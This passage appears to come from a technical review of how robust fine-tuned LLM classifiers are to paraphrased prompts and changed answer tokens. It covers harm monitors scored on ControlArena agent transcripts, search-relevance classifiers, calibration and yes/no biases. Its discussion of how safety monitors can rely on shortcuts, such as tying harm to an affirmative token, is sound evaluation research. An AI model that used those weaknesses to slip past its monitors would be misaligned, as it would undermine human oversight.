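The paraphrase test is weaker than the answer-format test because Martin and Roger describe only one paraphrase. If a classifier failed on one in five reasonable paraphrases, a test with a single paraphrase would miss the problem 80% of the time. The test may also have been easy. If it used the cyber-harm conversations, most of them were clear cases, which can keep their class even when a new wording changes their scores a lot. A classifier that judges harm regardless of the question would also pass both tests, and Martin and Roger did find failures of this kind when they changed the question itself.

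Those failures don't seem to come from general damage to the model. After training on 42,000 cyber-harm examples, Qwen3-8B's score went from 0.854 to 0.856 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and from 0.595 to 0.596 on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning.

### From a single token to written reasoning

Martin and Roger also tested a much larger change of format. They trained Qwen3-8B only on single-token answers about cyber harm, then had it reason in thinking mode before rating text from 0 to 100. With the rating as the score, AUROC rose from 0.84 before training to 0.94 after. They report these figures in their introduction without naming the test set. The only rating prompt they print is for the ControlArena transcripts, so the test probably changed the question and the type of text as well as the format.

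A purely token-level shortcut does not easily explain this. During training, the adapter only had to make "1" or "0" more likely right after the prompt. In thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and no training example contained any reasoning. A shortcut tied to the first token of the answer would help little there.

The reasoned answers don't fit one version of the shortcut that could still work, in which the model habitually writes "0" for harmless texts and "1" for harmful ones. Because the ratings consist of digits, that habit might lead it to rate harmless texts 0 and harmful ones 10 or 100, which would put them in the right order. Martin and Roger ran the model eight times on each transcript. When the trained model mentioned an unrequested action, it usually did so in nearly all eight runs, whereas the untrained model mentioned such actions only sporadically.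 The trained model was also more likely to give a high rating after mentioning one. Its ratings of harmless transcripts rose slightly, though they stayed well below 50, while a habit of writing "0" would have lowered them.

For comparison, Martin and Roger trained directly on reasoned answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model reasons, gives a rating and receives a reward if the rating is on the correct side of 50. Single-token training transferred well enough to give comparable results in thinking mode, and single-token training followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results. They caution that they did little to tune the reinforcement learning.

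Improvements also carried over in the other direction. Martin and Roger had the model label the training texts in thinking mode, trained it on those labels with single-token answers, and repeated this five times. In both formats, the final model did almost as well as one trained on the correct labels.

Qwen3's thinking and instruct modes share all their weights. They differ only in a few tokens of the prompt template, which in instruct mode inserts an empty block where the reasoning would go. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with thinking switched off. Its accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 0.17 to 0.43, but the original model already reached 0.74 with thinking switched on. They then reset a small component of the trained model's activations, one that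 distinguishes the two modes, to its original value, and 75% of the gain disappeared. Most of the gain therefore seems to have been ability that the model already had in thinking mode.

Something similar could explain part of Martin and Roger's gain in single-token answers, since their starting model was also much better with thinking. It can't explain the rise from 0.84 to 0.94, because in that case thinking mode itself improved. But because both modes share the same weights, transfer between them is less surprising than it seems from their different outputs.

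Preliminary results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that has no instruct mode, are less impressive. The model started near or below chance when forced to answer without reasoning, and improved a lot with training. With reasoning, the gains were small, and Martin and Roger call them inconsistent. So other model families may not show a large gain in reasoned answers.

### Calibration and separation

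Martin and Roger conclude that training improved the model's general ability at the task. Their AUROC results support this, but the rise in consistency could have other explanations.

One is calibration. Suppose an untrained classifier judges three harmless and three harmful messages, and its log-odds scores are always 2 lower with digits than with words. It ranks the messages perfectly in both formats, yet two of them change class. There are at least two ways to remove the disagreement without making the model treat the formats more alike in any deeper sense:

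| | Scores with "yes"/"no" | Scores with "1"/"0" | Messages that change class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | −4.5, −3.5, −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 2 of 6 |
| Add 2 to the digit scores | −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 0 of 6 |
| Spread the scores five times as far apart, keep the difference of 2 | −12.5, −7.5, −2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 12.5 | −14.5, −9.5, −4.5, 0.5, 5.5, 10.5 | 0 of 6 |

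Both changes may have happened in Martin and Roger's experiments. They plotted the scores on two of their datasets and found that the starting model was poorly calibrated and that training generally improved both the calibration and the separation of the scores.

Calibration doesn't require fine-tuning. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) averaged the log-probability of each answer token over 100 labelled questions, then subtracted these averages from the model's log-probabilities on other questions. On yes/no questions about short stories, this raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 59.0% to 87.9%. The version trained to follow instructions gained only 2.1 points, from 86.6%. A correction calculated for one prompt format kept at least 80% of its benefit on another in only 65 of 624 cases. A model whose bias changes this much between prompts will tend to give inconsistent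 answers.

With two answer tokens, this correction shifts every log-odds score by the same amount, so calibration doesn't explain why Martin and Roger's classifiers got better at ranking texts. But it could explain much of the gain in consistency between "1"/"0" and "yes"/"no", if they measured consistency by comparing predicted classes.

Higher accuracy would also raise agreement by itself. Without the values, we can't tell how much of the gain in consistency goes beyond what the gain in accuracy would predict.

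### Practice with the format

Alternatively, the model may have benefited more from practice at giving one-token verdicts than from anything it learned about harm. One of Martin and Roger's results points this way. Training on film reviews improved performance on the biology-reasoning dataset by a surprising amount. They attribute this partly to the starting model's extremely poor calibration on that dataset, but a uniform shift in its scores would not have improved the ranking, so something else must have changed too.

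Martin and Roger did not train on wrong labels, which would help to separate the two effects. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, ran this control on a different task, judging whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. He fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 general conversations. In three of the conditions below he added about 2,000 judgments of news articles. The labels were correct in one condition and random in another, and in a third the model answered an unrelated yes/no question about the topic of the same articles. Laubrock reports the results as d′, a measure of sensitivity that he calculated from AUROC. Converted back, they are roughly:

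| Added judgments | AUROC on new articles like those in training | AUROC on students' chat messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Unrelated question | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Random labels | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Correct labels | 0.999 | 0.34 |

Practice with the format brought Laubrock's model only to about chance on news articles, and correct labels produced almost all of the gain. Practice is therefore less likely to explain Martin and Roger's improvements in AUROC, though their models had already learned to follow instructions and Laubrock's had not. The result is weak evidence about consistency, because the random labels and the unrelated question could still have made the model's answers more alike across formats.

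The chat messages show that tests that change only the prompt can miss a fault. The model trained on correct labels did worse than chance on these messages, because the features that distinguish AI-written news from human news did not distinguish the chat messages in the same way. A classifier with this fault could give the same wrong answers in digits, in words and under every paraphrase. Anthropic researchers found a milder version when they fine-tuned models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Martin and Roger's harm classifiers generalized better in one case, where training on cyber harm gave 75% of the improvement on ControlArena that training on ControlArena itself gave.

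### Tests that would separate the explanations

Martin and Roger changed the answer tokens but kept their polarity. In both versions, the affirmative token, "1" or "yes", means that the text meets the criterion. A classifier could have learned to answer affirmatively for harmful texts while ignoring what the prompt says each token stands for. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that in a yes/no question, each verdict is normally tied to the same answer word, in the same position in the prompt. This is also true of the single-token prompts that Martin and Roger print, where "1" always means a match and comes first.

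Four further tests would help:

| Test | Expected result if the classifier judges harm better in any format | Expected result under another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate the untrained model separately for each format | The trained classifier is still clearly more consistent | Calibration: the untrained model becomes about as consistent |
| Measure kappa for errors between formats, on messages that are hard for both versions | Kappa rises | Accuracy: agreement rises but kappa doesn't |
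| Train on random labels or an unrelated question | Consistency hardly improves | Practice: consistency improves about as much as with correct labels |
| Make "0" or "no" the answer for harmful texts | AUROC stays high | A fixed link between harm and affirmative answers: AUROC falls far below 0.5 |

For the last of these, *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) provides a useful design. It uses "A" and "B" as answer tokens and randomly chooses which one means "true" for each question. Swapping the two while keeping the statement fixed shows how much the model's probability for the same answer depends on the token. That paper found a large effect. Martin and Roger could run this test and the first two in the table on their existing classifiers. Only the test with random labels or an unrelated question would require training new ones.

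## Search-relevance classifiers tested on ten rewordings

Martin and Roger describe only one paraphrase of their instruction. Choi tested ten paraphrases on five models, using a different task in which the model reads a search query and a passage and answers "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". Fine-tuning made the two smallest models much less sensitive to wording. Its effect on the three larger models was small or unclear, and for one of them it depended on which instruction Choi used in training.

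### Training pairs, instructions and scores

Choi trained on 10,000 query-passage pairs from MS MARCO, a large collection of real search queries. MS MARCO often marks just one passage per query as relevant and marks none as irrelevant (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020, *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track*). The "Irrelevant" training examples therefore have to come from unjudged passages, and a few of those may answer the query.

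Each training run used a single fixed instruction. Choi wrote three of them:

- The *short* instruction only states the task.
- The *detailed* instruction gives the longest definition of relevance.
- The *exclusion* instruction adds criteria for rejecting passages that are merely on the same topic or only partly related.

They differ in several ways at once, so Choi doesn't attribute any result to length or to another single property.

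Choi trained rank-8 adapters on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters), Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. All models used the same settings, with three passes over the data and a learning rate one fifth of Martin and Roger's. Choi ran each condition three times with different random seeds, which changed the adapter's starting weights and the order of the examples but not the examples themselves.

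All models were tested on the same ten instructions. GPT-5.5 drafted them, which may have made the test easier. In Arabzadeh and Clarke's *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (2025), 15 researchers and 15 language models each wrote their own relevance prompts, and 12 from each group were usable. The kappa between GPT-4o's binary judgments and human labels had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across the model-written prompts and 0.31 across the human-written ones. The writers worked from general guidelines rather than paraphrasing a common instruction, so some human-written prompts may have described slightly different tasks. Even so, Choi's ten instructions probably vary less than instructions written by ten developers would.

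For each query, Choi sorted the candidate passages by their log-odds score, using the probability of the whole word where a label has several tokens. Choi measured performance with *nDCG@10*, which rates the first ten passages and gives more credit for more relevant passages and higher positions. This rating is divided by that of the best possible order, so 1 is perfect. The test has 43 queries from TREC 2019, an evaluation of search systems in which human assessors graded passages on a four-point scale. Instruction sensitivity is the standard deviation of nDCG@10 across the ten instructions, averaged over the three seeds.

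### Large improvements in the small models

| Model | Training instruction | Average nDCG@10 | Worst and best wording | Instruction sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0.375 | 0.200 to 0.475 | 0.0905 |
| | Short | 0.524 | 0.480 to 0.555 | 0.0265 |
| | Detailed | 0.502 | 0.455 to 0.547 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.638 | 0.568 to 0.691 | 0.0332 |
| | Short | 0.724 | 0.699 to 0.741 | 0.0143 |
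| | Detailed | 0.710 | 0.685 to 0.728 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.710 | 0.689 to 0.727 | 0.0126 |
| | Short | 0.741 | 0.727 to 0.751 | 0.0086 |
| | Detailed | 0.729 | 0.690 to 0.746 | 0.0189 |

Sensitivity fell by about 70% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 55% in the 4-billion-parameter one, with little difference between the short and detailed instructions. In a paired bootstrap over queries, all four changes were clearly below zero. For example, the change for Qwen3-1.7B with the short instruction was −0.064 (95% interval −0.085 to −0.042).

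Most of this came from wordings on which the untrained model had done badly. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B scored below 0.30 on three of the ten instructions. Training with the short instruction raised those three scores by 0.21 to 0.28 and the other seven by 0.07 to 0.17. Its lowest score after training was slightly higher than its highest score before. The spread across the other seven wordings also fell, from about 0.030 to 0.013, based on Choi's averages for each wording.

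Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B did poorly at this task. Craswell and colleagues report 0.506 on the same queries for BM25, a standard keyword-matching method. The comparison is rough, because BM25 searched the full collection while Choi's models only sorted candidates, but it suggests that fine-tuning raised Qwen3-1.7B from well below BM25 to about its level. A model that can barely do the task under some wordings can become much more consistent just by learning the task. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) similarly argue that Llama-3.1-8B gained little robustness from extra training methods because it already did well after ordinary fine-tuning.

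Before training, larger Qwen3 models were much less sensitive to rewording than smaller ones. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found the same tendency across 50 open models, using a measure based on how combinations of input words affect the output. They also found that models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive than base models. But they compared separately released models, so their results don't show how training on one task changes a given model's sensitivity.

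After training with the short instruction, Qwen3-1.7B was less sensitive to rewording than the untrained Qwen3-4B (0.0265 against 0.0332), although it was still much worse at ranking (0.524 against 0.638). This suggests that training did more than make the small model resemble a larger one. The trained model may have learned a fixed way of judging relevance that relies less on the instruction. Testing ten paraphrases can't rule this out, because a classifier that ignored its instruction would also give consistent answers across rewordings.

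### Mixed results in the larger models

With Qwen3-8B, sensitivity changed by −0.0039 with the short instruction (interval −0.0151 to 0.0032) and by +0.0063 with the detailed one (interval −0.0073 to 0.0166). Both intervals include zero, so neither change is reliable by itself. The difference between the two changes is 0.0103, and its interval (0.0021 to 0.0173) excludes zero.

This is less paradoxical than it looks. Both changes subtract the same starting value, and it cancels when one change is subtracted from the other:

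(0.0189 − 0.0126) − (0.0086 − 0.0126) = 0.0189 − 0.0086 = 0.0103

The difference is therefore between two trained models. It is decent evidence that the training instruction affects how sensitive Qwen3-8B ends up, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the model more or less sensitive than it was before.

Changes this small are hard to detect with only 43 queries. Suppose all wordings work equally well on average, but each one randomly shifts each query's nDCG@10, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The average over 43 queries would still vary between wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.08 / √43 ≈ 0.012. That is almost the entire sensitivity of the untrained Qwen3-8B, so training may have had little real sensitivity to remove.

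The apparent increase in spread also looks less worrying because nearly all of it comes from one of the ten wordings. After training with the detailed instruction, Qwen3-8B improved on eight wordings and got slightly worse on two. The larger drop, from 0.702 to 0.690, was on the wording whose results also varied most between seeds. Without that wording, the spread of Choi's averages is about 0.013 both before and after training. Removing it also cuts the difference between the two training instructions roughly in half, but the model trained with the short instruction still has the smaller spread, at about 0.007.

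Choi concludes that average performance and robustness are separate outcomes, and the Qwen3-8B results partly support this. Training with the detailed instruction raised the average by 0.020 and the best wording's score by 0.019, but did not change the worst wording's score. A developer would still prefer this model to the untrained one on most wordings. The short instruction gave both the higher average and the lower sensitivity at all three Qwen3 sizes, so choosing a training instruction required no trade-off between the two outcomes.

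Choi used the exclusion instruction only with Qwen3-8B, where sensitivity was 0.0106 higher than with the short instruction (interval 0.0025 to 0.0173). This comparison and the one for the detailed instruction use the same three runs with the short instruction, so the second result is not an independent replication of the first. The differences by seed were 0.0116, 0.0064 and 0.0128 for the detailed instruction and 0.0107, 0.0070 and 0.0142 for the exclusion instruction. They rise and fall together, as one would expect if much of the variation came from the shared runs. All six are positive, and both results held when any one seed was left out. But perhaps the short instruction was unusually good, and most others would do about as well as the detailed one. Choi acknowledges that three instructions are too few to tell.

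The other two models don't settle the matter:

| Model | Before training | After, short | After, detailed | Detailed minus short (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 | 0.0034 (−0.0043 to 0.0115) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 | 0.0009 (−0.0030 to 0.0069) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 | 0.0103 (0.0021 to 0.0173) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 | 0.0024 (−0.0013 to 0.0086) |
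| Mistral-7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 | −0.0009 (−0.0044 to 0.0027) |

Gemma-2-9B differs in the same direction as Qwen3-8B in all three seeds, but its interval includes zero. Mistral-7B shows no such pattern. Only Qwen3-8B's difference is reliable. It would probably remain so after correcting for the five models tested, since only 0.4% of the bootstrap samples gave a difference of zero or less. This is still a result about one model, and Choi warns against treating 8 billion parameters as a general turning point.

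Mistral-7B also doesn't fit well with the idea that room to improve explains all the differences between models. It started out more sensitive than Qwen3-8B, yet its sensitivity fell by only 5% with the short instruction and 11% with the detailed one. Choi didn't tune the training settings for each model, so they may have suited Mistral-7B less well. Differences in the models' original training could also explain the result, since the study doesn't identify a mechanism.

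### Product search and the scoring method

Choi's second task comes from ESCI, a dataset of shopping queries and products with four labels. *eCeLLM* (2024), which trains models for online shopping, gives examples of each: a water bottle with the requested material and size is an exact match, a fleece is a substitute for a "sweater", track pants are a complement to "running shoes", and socks are irrelevant to "telescope". When the only answers are "Relevant" and "Irrelevant", it isn't obvious which one fits a product like the fleece, so small differences in how strict an instruction sounds could matter more here than with passages.

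Choi trained Qwen3-8B with one of two instructions, here called A and B, and measured its accuracy under ten instructions. Unlike in the MS MARCO test, these include the training instructions. Choi obtained answers both by free generation, always taking the most probable next token, and by forced choice between the two complete labels.

| | Average accuracy, free generation | Average accuracy, forced choice | Sensitivity, free generation | Sensitivity, forced choice |
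|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.656 | 0.655 | 0.0121 | 0.0136 |
| Trained with A | 0.672 | 0.674 | 0.0141 | 0.0119 |
| Trained with B | 0.670 | 0.672 | 0.0171 | 0.0138 |

Both methods show the same modest gain in accuracy. Training seems to make the model more sensitive to wording under free generation, while under forced choice sensitivity falls slightly or stays about the same. Unreadable answers can't explain this difference, because 99.8% of the generated outputs were valid labels. The direction of the difference is surprising because Hua and colleagues attributed much of the sensitivity in earlier studies to likelihood scoring.

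Choi doesn't identify the cause. The methods can disagree when the labels differ in length. Suppose "Relevant" is one token with probability 0.49, and "Irrelevant" is two tokens, the first with probability 0.51 and the second with probability 0.95 given the first. Free generation picks the more probable first token and produces "Irrelevant". Forced choice compares the probabilities of the full labels, 0.49 and 0.51 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48, and picks "Relevant". Only examples near the boundary would change class this way, but the effects at issue are small enough for those examples to matter.

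These figures are very small. All the accuracies before training are multiples of 1/600, which suggests a test set of 600 examples. If so, the rise from 0.0121 to 0.0141 under free generation is about as large as the effect of one example on accuracy. Choi calculated bootstrap intervals for the MS MARCO comparisons but not for these, so the rise may be noise.

For the model trained with A, the increase in spread also depends on including A in the test. Under free generation, this model's accuracy rose by 5.5 percentage points on A and by an average of 1.1 points on the other nine instructions. Without A, the spread of Choi's averages falls from about 0.012 to 0.008 with free generation and from 0.014 to 0.008 with forced choice, so the model became more consistent across the nine wordings it hadn't seen in training. For the model trained with B, the two methods still give conflicting results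 when B is left out. The spread rises from 0.012 to 0.015 with free generation and falls from 0.013 to 0.011 with forced choice.

Developers should therefore test a classifier with the scoring method they will use in deployment. The ESCI result is also best read separately from the Qwen3-8B result on MS MARCO, where Choi used label probabilities throughout.

### Averages and individual answers

Choi's sensitivity measure is a spread of averages, so it doesn't show how often a rewording changes the answer for a given passage. nDCG@10 is especially uninformative about this because, like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when a rewording lowers every relevance score by the same amount.

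Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, kept the grading rubric fixed and changed only the tone around it, from rude to extremely polite. Eight models without task-specific training graded query-passage pairs from TREC 2019 and 2020 on a scale from 0 to 3. Five of them graded all 3,498 pairs, and three flagship models graded a 40% subsample. DeepSeek V4 Flash became stricter at both extremes of tone. This raised its kappa with the human grades from 0.43 to 0.48, apparently because it had been too lenient, not because it got better at telling passages apart. Across all models and tones, average nDCG@10 never moved by more than 0.011, but the order of the passages still changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for two identical orders, fell as low as 0.743. So a nearly constant nDCG@10 can hide changes in the ranking as well as in the labels.

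Accuracy can stay the same when individual answers change, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Qwen3-1.7B was equally accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, whether it answered the original questions or took a majority vote across paraphrases. Yet for 23% of the questions, the original answer and the majority answer received different grades. That experiment reworded the questions and didn't involve fine-tuning, so the 23% figure doesn't carry over to Choi's classifiers.

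In Choi's ESCI results, two wordings that each give an accuracy of 0.67 could agree on anywhere from 34% to 100% of the examples.

Real agreement is probably well above the minimum. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) labels job tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation, and 84% to 89% of 1,000 tasks kept their original label under each of three rewordings of the prompt. On the finer scale behind those labels, 96% to 98% of tasks stayed within one step of their original level, so most of the changed labels came from one-step shifts across the boundary.

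Choi could measure this on the existing classifiers without further training, because each passage already has a log-odds score under each of the ten instructions, before and after fine-tuning. Choi could label a passage "Relevant" when its score is above zero, then compute the pairwise agreement and the label flip rate. Comparing the labels with the human grades would show how much of any gain comes from higher accuracy.

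## What happens when the answer tokens change

Choi kept the labels "Relevant" and "Irrelevant" throughout, and Martin and Roger only replaced "1" and "0" with "yes" and "no". Developers can change the answer tokens in more demanding ways, and a classifier may stay consistent under one kind of change but not another.

### Four different changes

Suppose the fraud classifier's prompt asks "Does this message ask for help with fraud?" Four changes to the prompt are easy to confuse:

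| Change | New wording | Correct output for a fraud request | Correct output for a harmless message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer "yes" if it does and "no" if it doesn't. | "yes" | "no" |
| Synonym | Answer "true" if it does and "false" if it doesn't. | "true" | "false" |
| Arbitrary symbol | Answer "foo" if it does and "bar" if it doesn't. | "foo" | "bar" |
| Reversed assignment | Answer "no" if it does and "yes" if it doesn't. | "no" | "yes" |
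| Reversed question | "Is this message free of any request for help with fraud?" Answer "yes" if it is and "no" if it isn't. | "no" | "yes" |

Reversing the assignment and reversing the question lead to the same correct outputs, but they test different things. When the question is reversed, the model has to answer the opposite question, with "no" keeping its ordinary meaning. When the assignment is reversed, the question stays the same, but the model has to write "no" about a message that does ask for help with fraud. A classifier that always links fraud with "yes" fails both tests.

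A reversed question must also be the exact opposite of the original. "Is this message safe?" is not the opposite of a question about whether the message involves fraud, because a message asking how to stalk someone is unsafe but has nothing to do with fraud. The correct answer to both questions is "no", so a model that answers both correctly would look inconsistent.

The order in which the prompt lists the two answers can also affect the model's response, although it never affects which answer is correct. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) gave language models personality questionnaires and separately tested the effects of replacing "Yes" and "No" with "True" and "False", negating the question, and reversing the order of the options.

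### Inferring the answer, then choosing a token

*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) proposes that a model handles unfamiliar labels in two steps. It first infers the answer in a form that doesn't depend on the label words, then maps that answer to the label the prompt calls for. The study used base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, and the prompts conveyed the labels through worked examples.

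To test the idea, they ran the same model on two prompts about whether one sentence follows from another. In the first prompt, the examples used the labels "true" and "false", and the model answered "true". In the second, the examples used "cat" for "true" and "dog" for "false", and the model answered "dog" for a different pair of sentences. They then copied the model's internal representation of the last token at one layer of the first run into the same layer of the second. Neither run would produce "cat" by itself, but the second run should output it if, at that layer, the model has inferred the answer but not yet chosen a label, because "cat" is the second prompt's label for "true".

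In Gemma-7B, the result depended on the layer:

| Layer of the copy | Most common output | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | "dog" | The first run had not yet worked out its answer |
| 18–20 | "cat" | The first run had an answer but had not chosen a label |
| 21–27 | Increasingly "true" | The first run had already chosen its label |

At layers 18 to 20, the copy produced the predicted label at least 70% of the time in nearly all settings, including "yes"/"no", "foo"/"bar" and "cat"/"dog". Tao and colleagues found similar patterns in three other models of up to 70 billion parameters, and on sentiment and topic classification.

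The copied representation might instead contain only a summary of the first pair of sentences, which the second run then judges for itself in its later layers. To check this, they gave the first run a different task on the same kind of text, such as identifying its domain, while the second run's prompt still showed the original task. The second run could give the first task's answer reliably only if the copy already contained it, and it did so more often than chance in all settings but one. They consider this weaker evidence because the success rates and the best layers varied more. They also mostly left out settings in which the model's accuracy was below 0.7, so the two steps may not describe models that handle their labels poorly.

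*From Directions to Cones* (2025) steered models' answers to factual questions by altering their internal representation of truth. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with "true" and "false" did not significantly change how well this worked. When the models could write anything, they sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein".

A model can recognise the correct class and still output the wrong token. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave base models eight examples that all had the label "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters got at most 12% of these prompts right, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had balanced labels. Liu then estimated which answer each layer of Llama-3.2-1B favoured. Layers 9 to 11 favoured "dog" almost every time, but by layer 14 the model never did.

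### What this predicts for fine-tuned classifiers

Tao and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so applying their account to fine-tuned classifiers is an extrapolation. The gain from training should carry over to new answer tokens if training improves how the model infers the answer, but not if it changes only the mapping to answer tokens, for instance by making "yes" more likely after texts that resemble fraud requests.

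A simple model shows how the tests would differ. Let h be the strength of the inferred answer, with positive values for fraud. Suppose that an untrained model gives a fraud request h = 1, and that its log-odds score for "yes" over "no" is h under the usual assignment and −h under the reversed one. Training could raise the usual score from 1 to 4 in two ways:

| | "yes" over "no", usual assignment | "foo" over "bar" | "yes" over "no", reversed assignment |
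|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Training raises h to 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Training adds 3 to "yes" for texts like this | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Sign of a correct score | Positive | Positive | Negative |

If the gain from fine-tuning comes from the mapping to answer tokens, switching to arbitrary symbols returns the classifier to its original accuracy. Reversing the assignment makes it less accurate than before fine-tuning, because it now answers "yes" where it used to answer "no" correctly. The reversed assignment is therefore the most informative of the three token changes. A synonym is the least informative, because training that favours "yes" might also favour "true". Martin and Roger's transfer from digits to words has this weakness, since "1" and "yes" are both affirmative.

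The reversed question is different because the inferred answer has to change. Getting better at recognising fraud will help a model here only if it still takes the question into account.

Real training could well do both, since adapters often cover every layer and either change lowers the loss. Developers could try to separate the two effects by switching off the adapter in the layers that do the mapping and measuring how much of the gain remains. They would need to interpret the result with some caution, because the adapter's layers learned to work together and removing some of them could itself hurt performance.

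### Evidence on arbitrary and reversed labels

In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested models on nine binary tasks with three groups of labels. For a positive film review, the natural labels were "positive", "1" and "yes", the neutral ones included "foo" and "lake", and the reversed ones were "negative", "0" and "no". The prompts stated which label to use for each class and gave no examples.

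Models with up to 30 billion parameters did worse with neutral labels than with natural ones, but the difference almost disappeared for the strongest OpenAI models of the time. Reversed labels still lowered average accuracy compared with natural ones, by 15.7 percentage points for GPT-4 and 11.8 points for ChatGPT. When the class names themselves were swapped, so that the correct label for a positive review was "negative", both models scored only about 50%.

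A score of 50% doesn't have to mean that a model is guessing. Suppose it judges 95% of reviews correctly but follows the reversed assignment only half of the time. Its accuracy is then:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50

Scores well below 50% are easier to interpret. Two older model families, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, had such scores with reversed labels, so they must often have recognised the class but given it its usual label. Current models may do much better, and these results are mainly useful for showing that arbitrary and reversed labels test different abilities.

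Fine-tuning can also replace the label names in the training data with symbols, which forces the model to work out the task from the examples in its prompt. Li and colleagues describe this method, called *symbol tuning*, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. Developers of a yes/no classifier could adapt it by varying the answer tokens and their assignment from one training example to the next. A model that always favoured "yes" for fraud would then do well on some examples and badly on others, so it could reach a low loss only by reading the assignment in each prompt. *Shieldstral*'s training data include reversed questions, which have a similar effect.

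Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, tested fine-tuned models with Li and colleagues' three kinds of label. They trained two Llama chat models on general questions and answers about images or their captions. Every fine-tuned version of Llama 2-Chat 7B scored lower than the original, except one trained on captions with instructions about the output format. In general, models trained with such instructions followed the labels better than models trained without them.

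This is weak evidence about classifiers. The training data weren't for a yes/no task, and the score measures how many words the output shares with the correct label, so it penalizes wordy answers as well as wrong ones. If the correct label is "positive", the output "the movie review is positive" scores only 0.4 out of 1. A falling score could therefore mean that the models had become wordier.

Neither Choi nor Martin and Roger reversed a classifier's labels after fine-tuning it, so there is little direct evidence on whether a classifier trained to output "1" for harm can output "0" for harm when prompted to.

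### Biases towards particular answers

Even a model that understands what each answer token stands for may prefer one of them. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* concludes that models tend to answer "no" in English, whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement. It found no clear pattern in German or Polish. All its texts were legal documents.

The paper's own counts make the English result less clear. Its prompts included "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of these for each text, so "yes" should make up 50% of its answers to the two questions together. Over 3,394 English questions, four of the five models were well above that:

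| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree…?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree…?" | Share of "yes" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 49% |

The evidence for a lean towards "no" comes from comparing yes/no questions with neutral ones. The neutral questions always listed the option equivalent to "yes" first, such as "Valid" before "Void". If the models tended to pick the first option, switching to a yes/no question would look like a shift towards "no".

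Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models the same questions in a yes/no format and as a choice between two statements. For each format, they subtracted the accuracy on questions with a positive answer from the accuracy on those with a negative answer. This difference was consistently larger in the yes/no format, so the models leaned more towards a negative answer when they had to write "No". However, the choice format also spelled out both statements in full, so the formats differed in more than their answer tokens.

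The lean was strongest on questions that a model lacked the knowledge to answer. A constant bias would produce this pattern, because it changes the predicted class only in borderline cases.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* separates three sources of such a lean: the answer word, its position in the prompt and the verdict it expresses. The study asked ten recent models whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it, and varied which answer the prompt listed first. It then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B", and varied which label stood for which verdict. It scored each effect from −1 to 1, with positive values favouring "yes", the first-listed option or the affirmative verdict.

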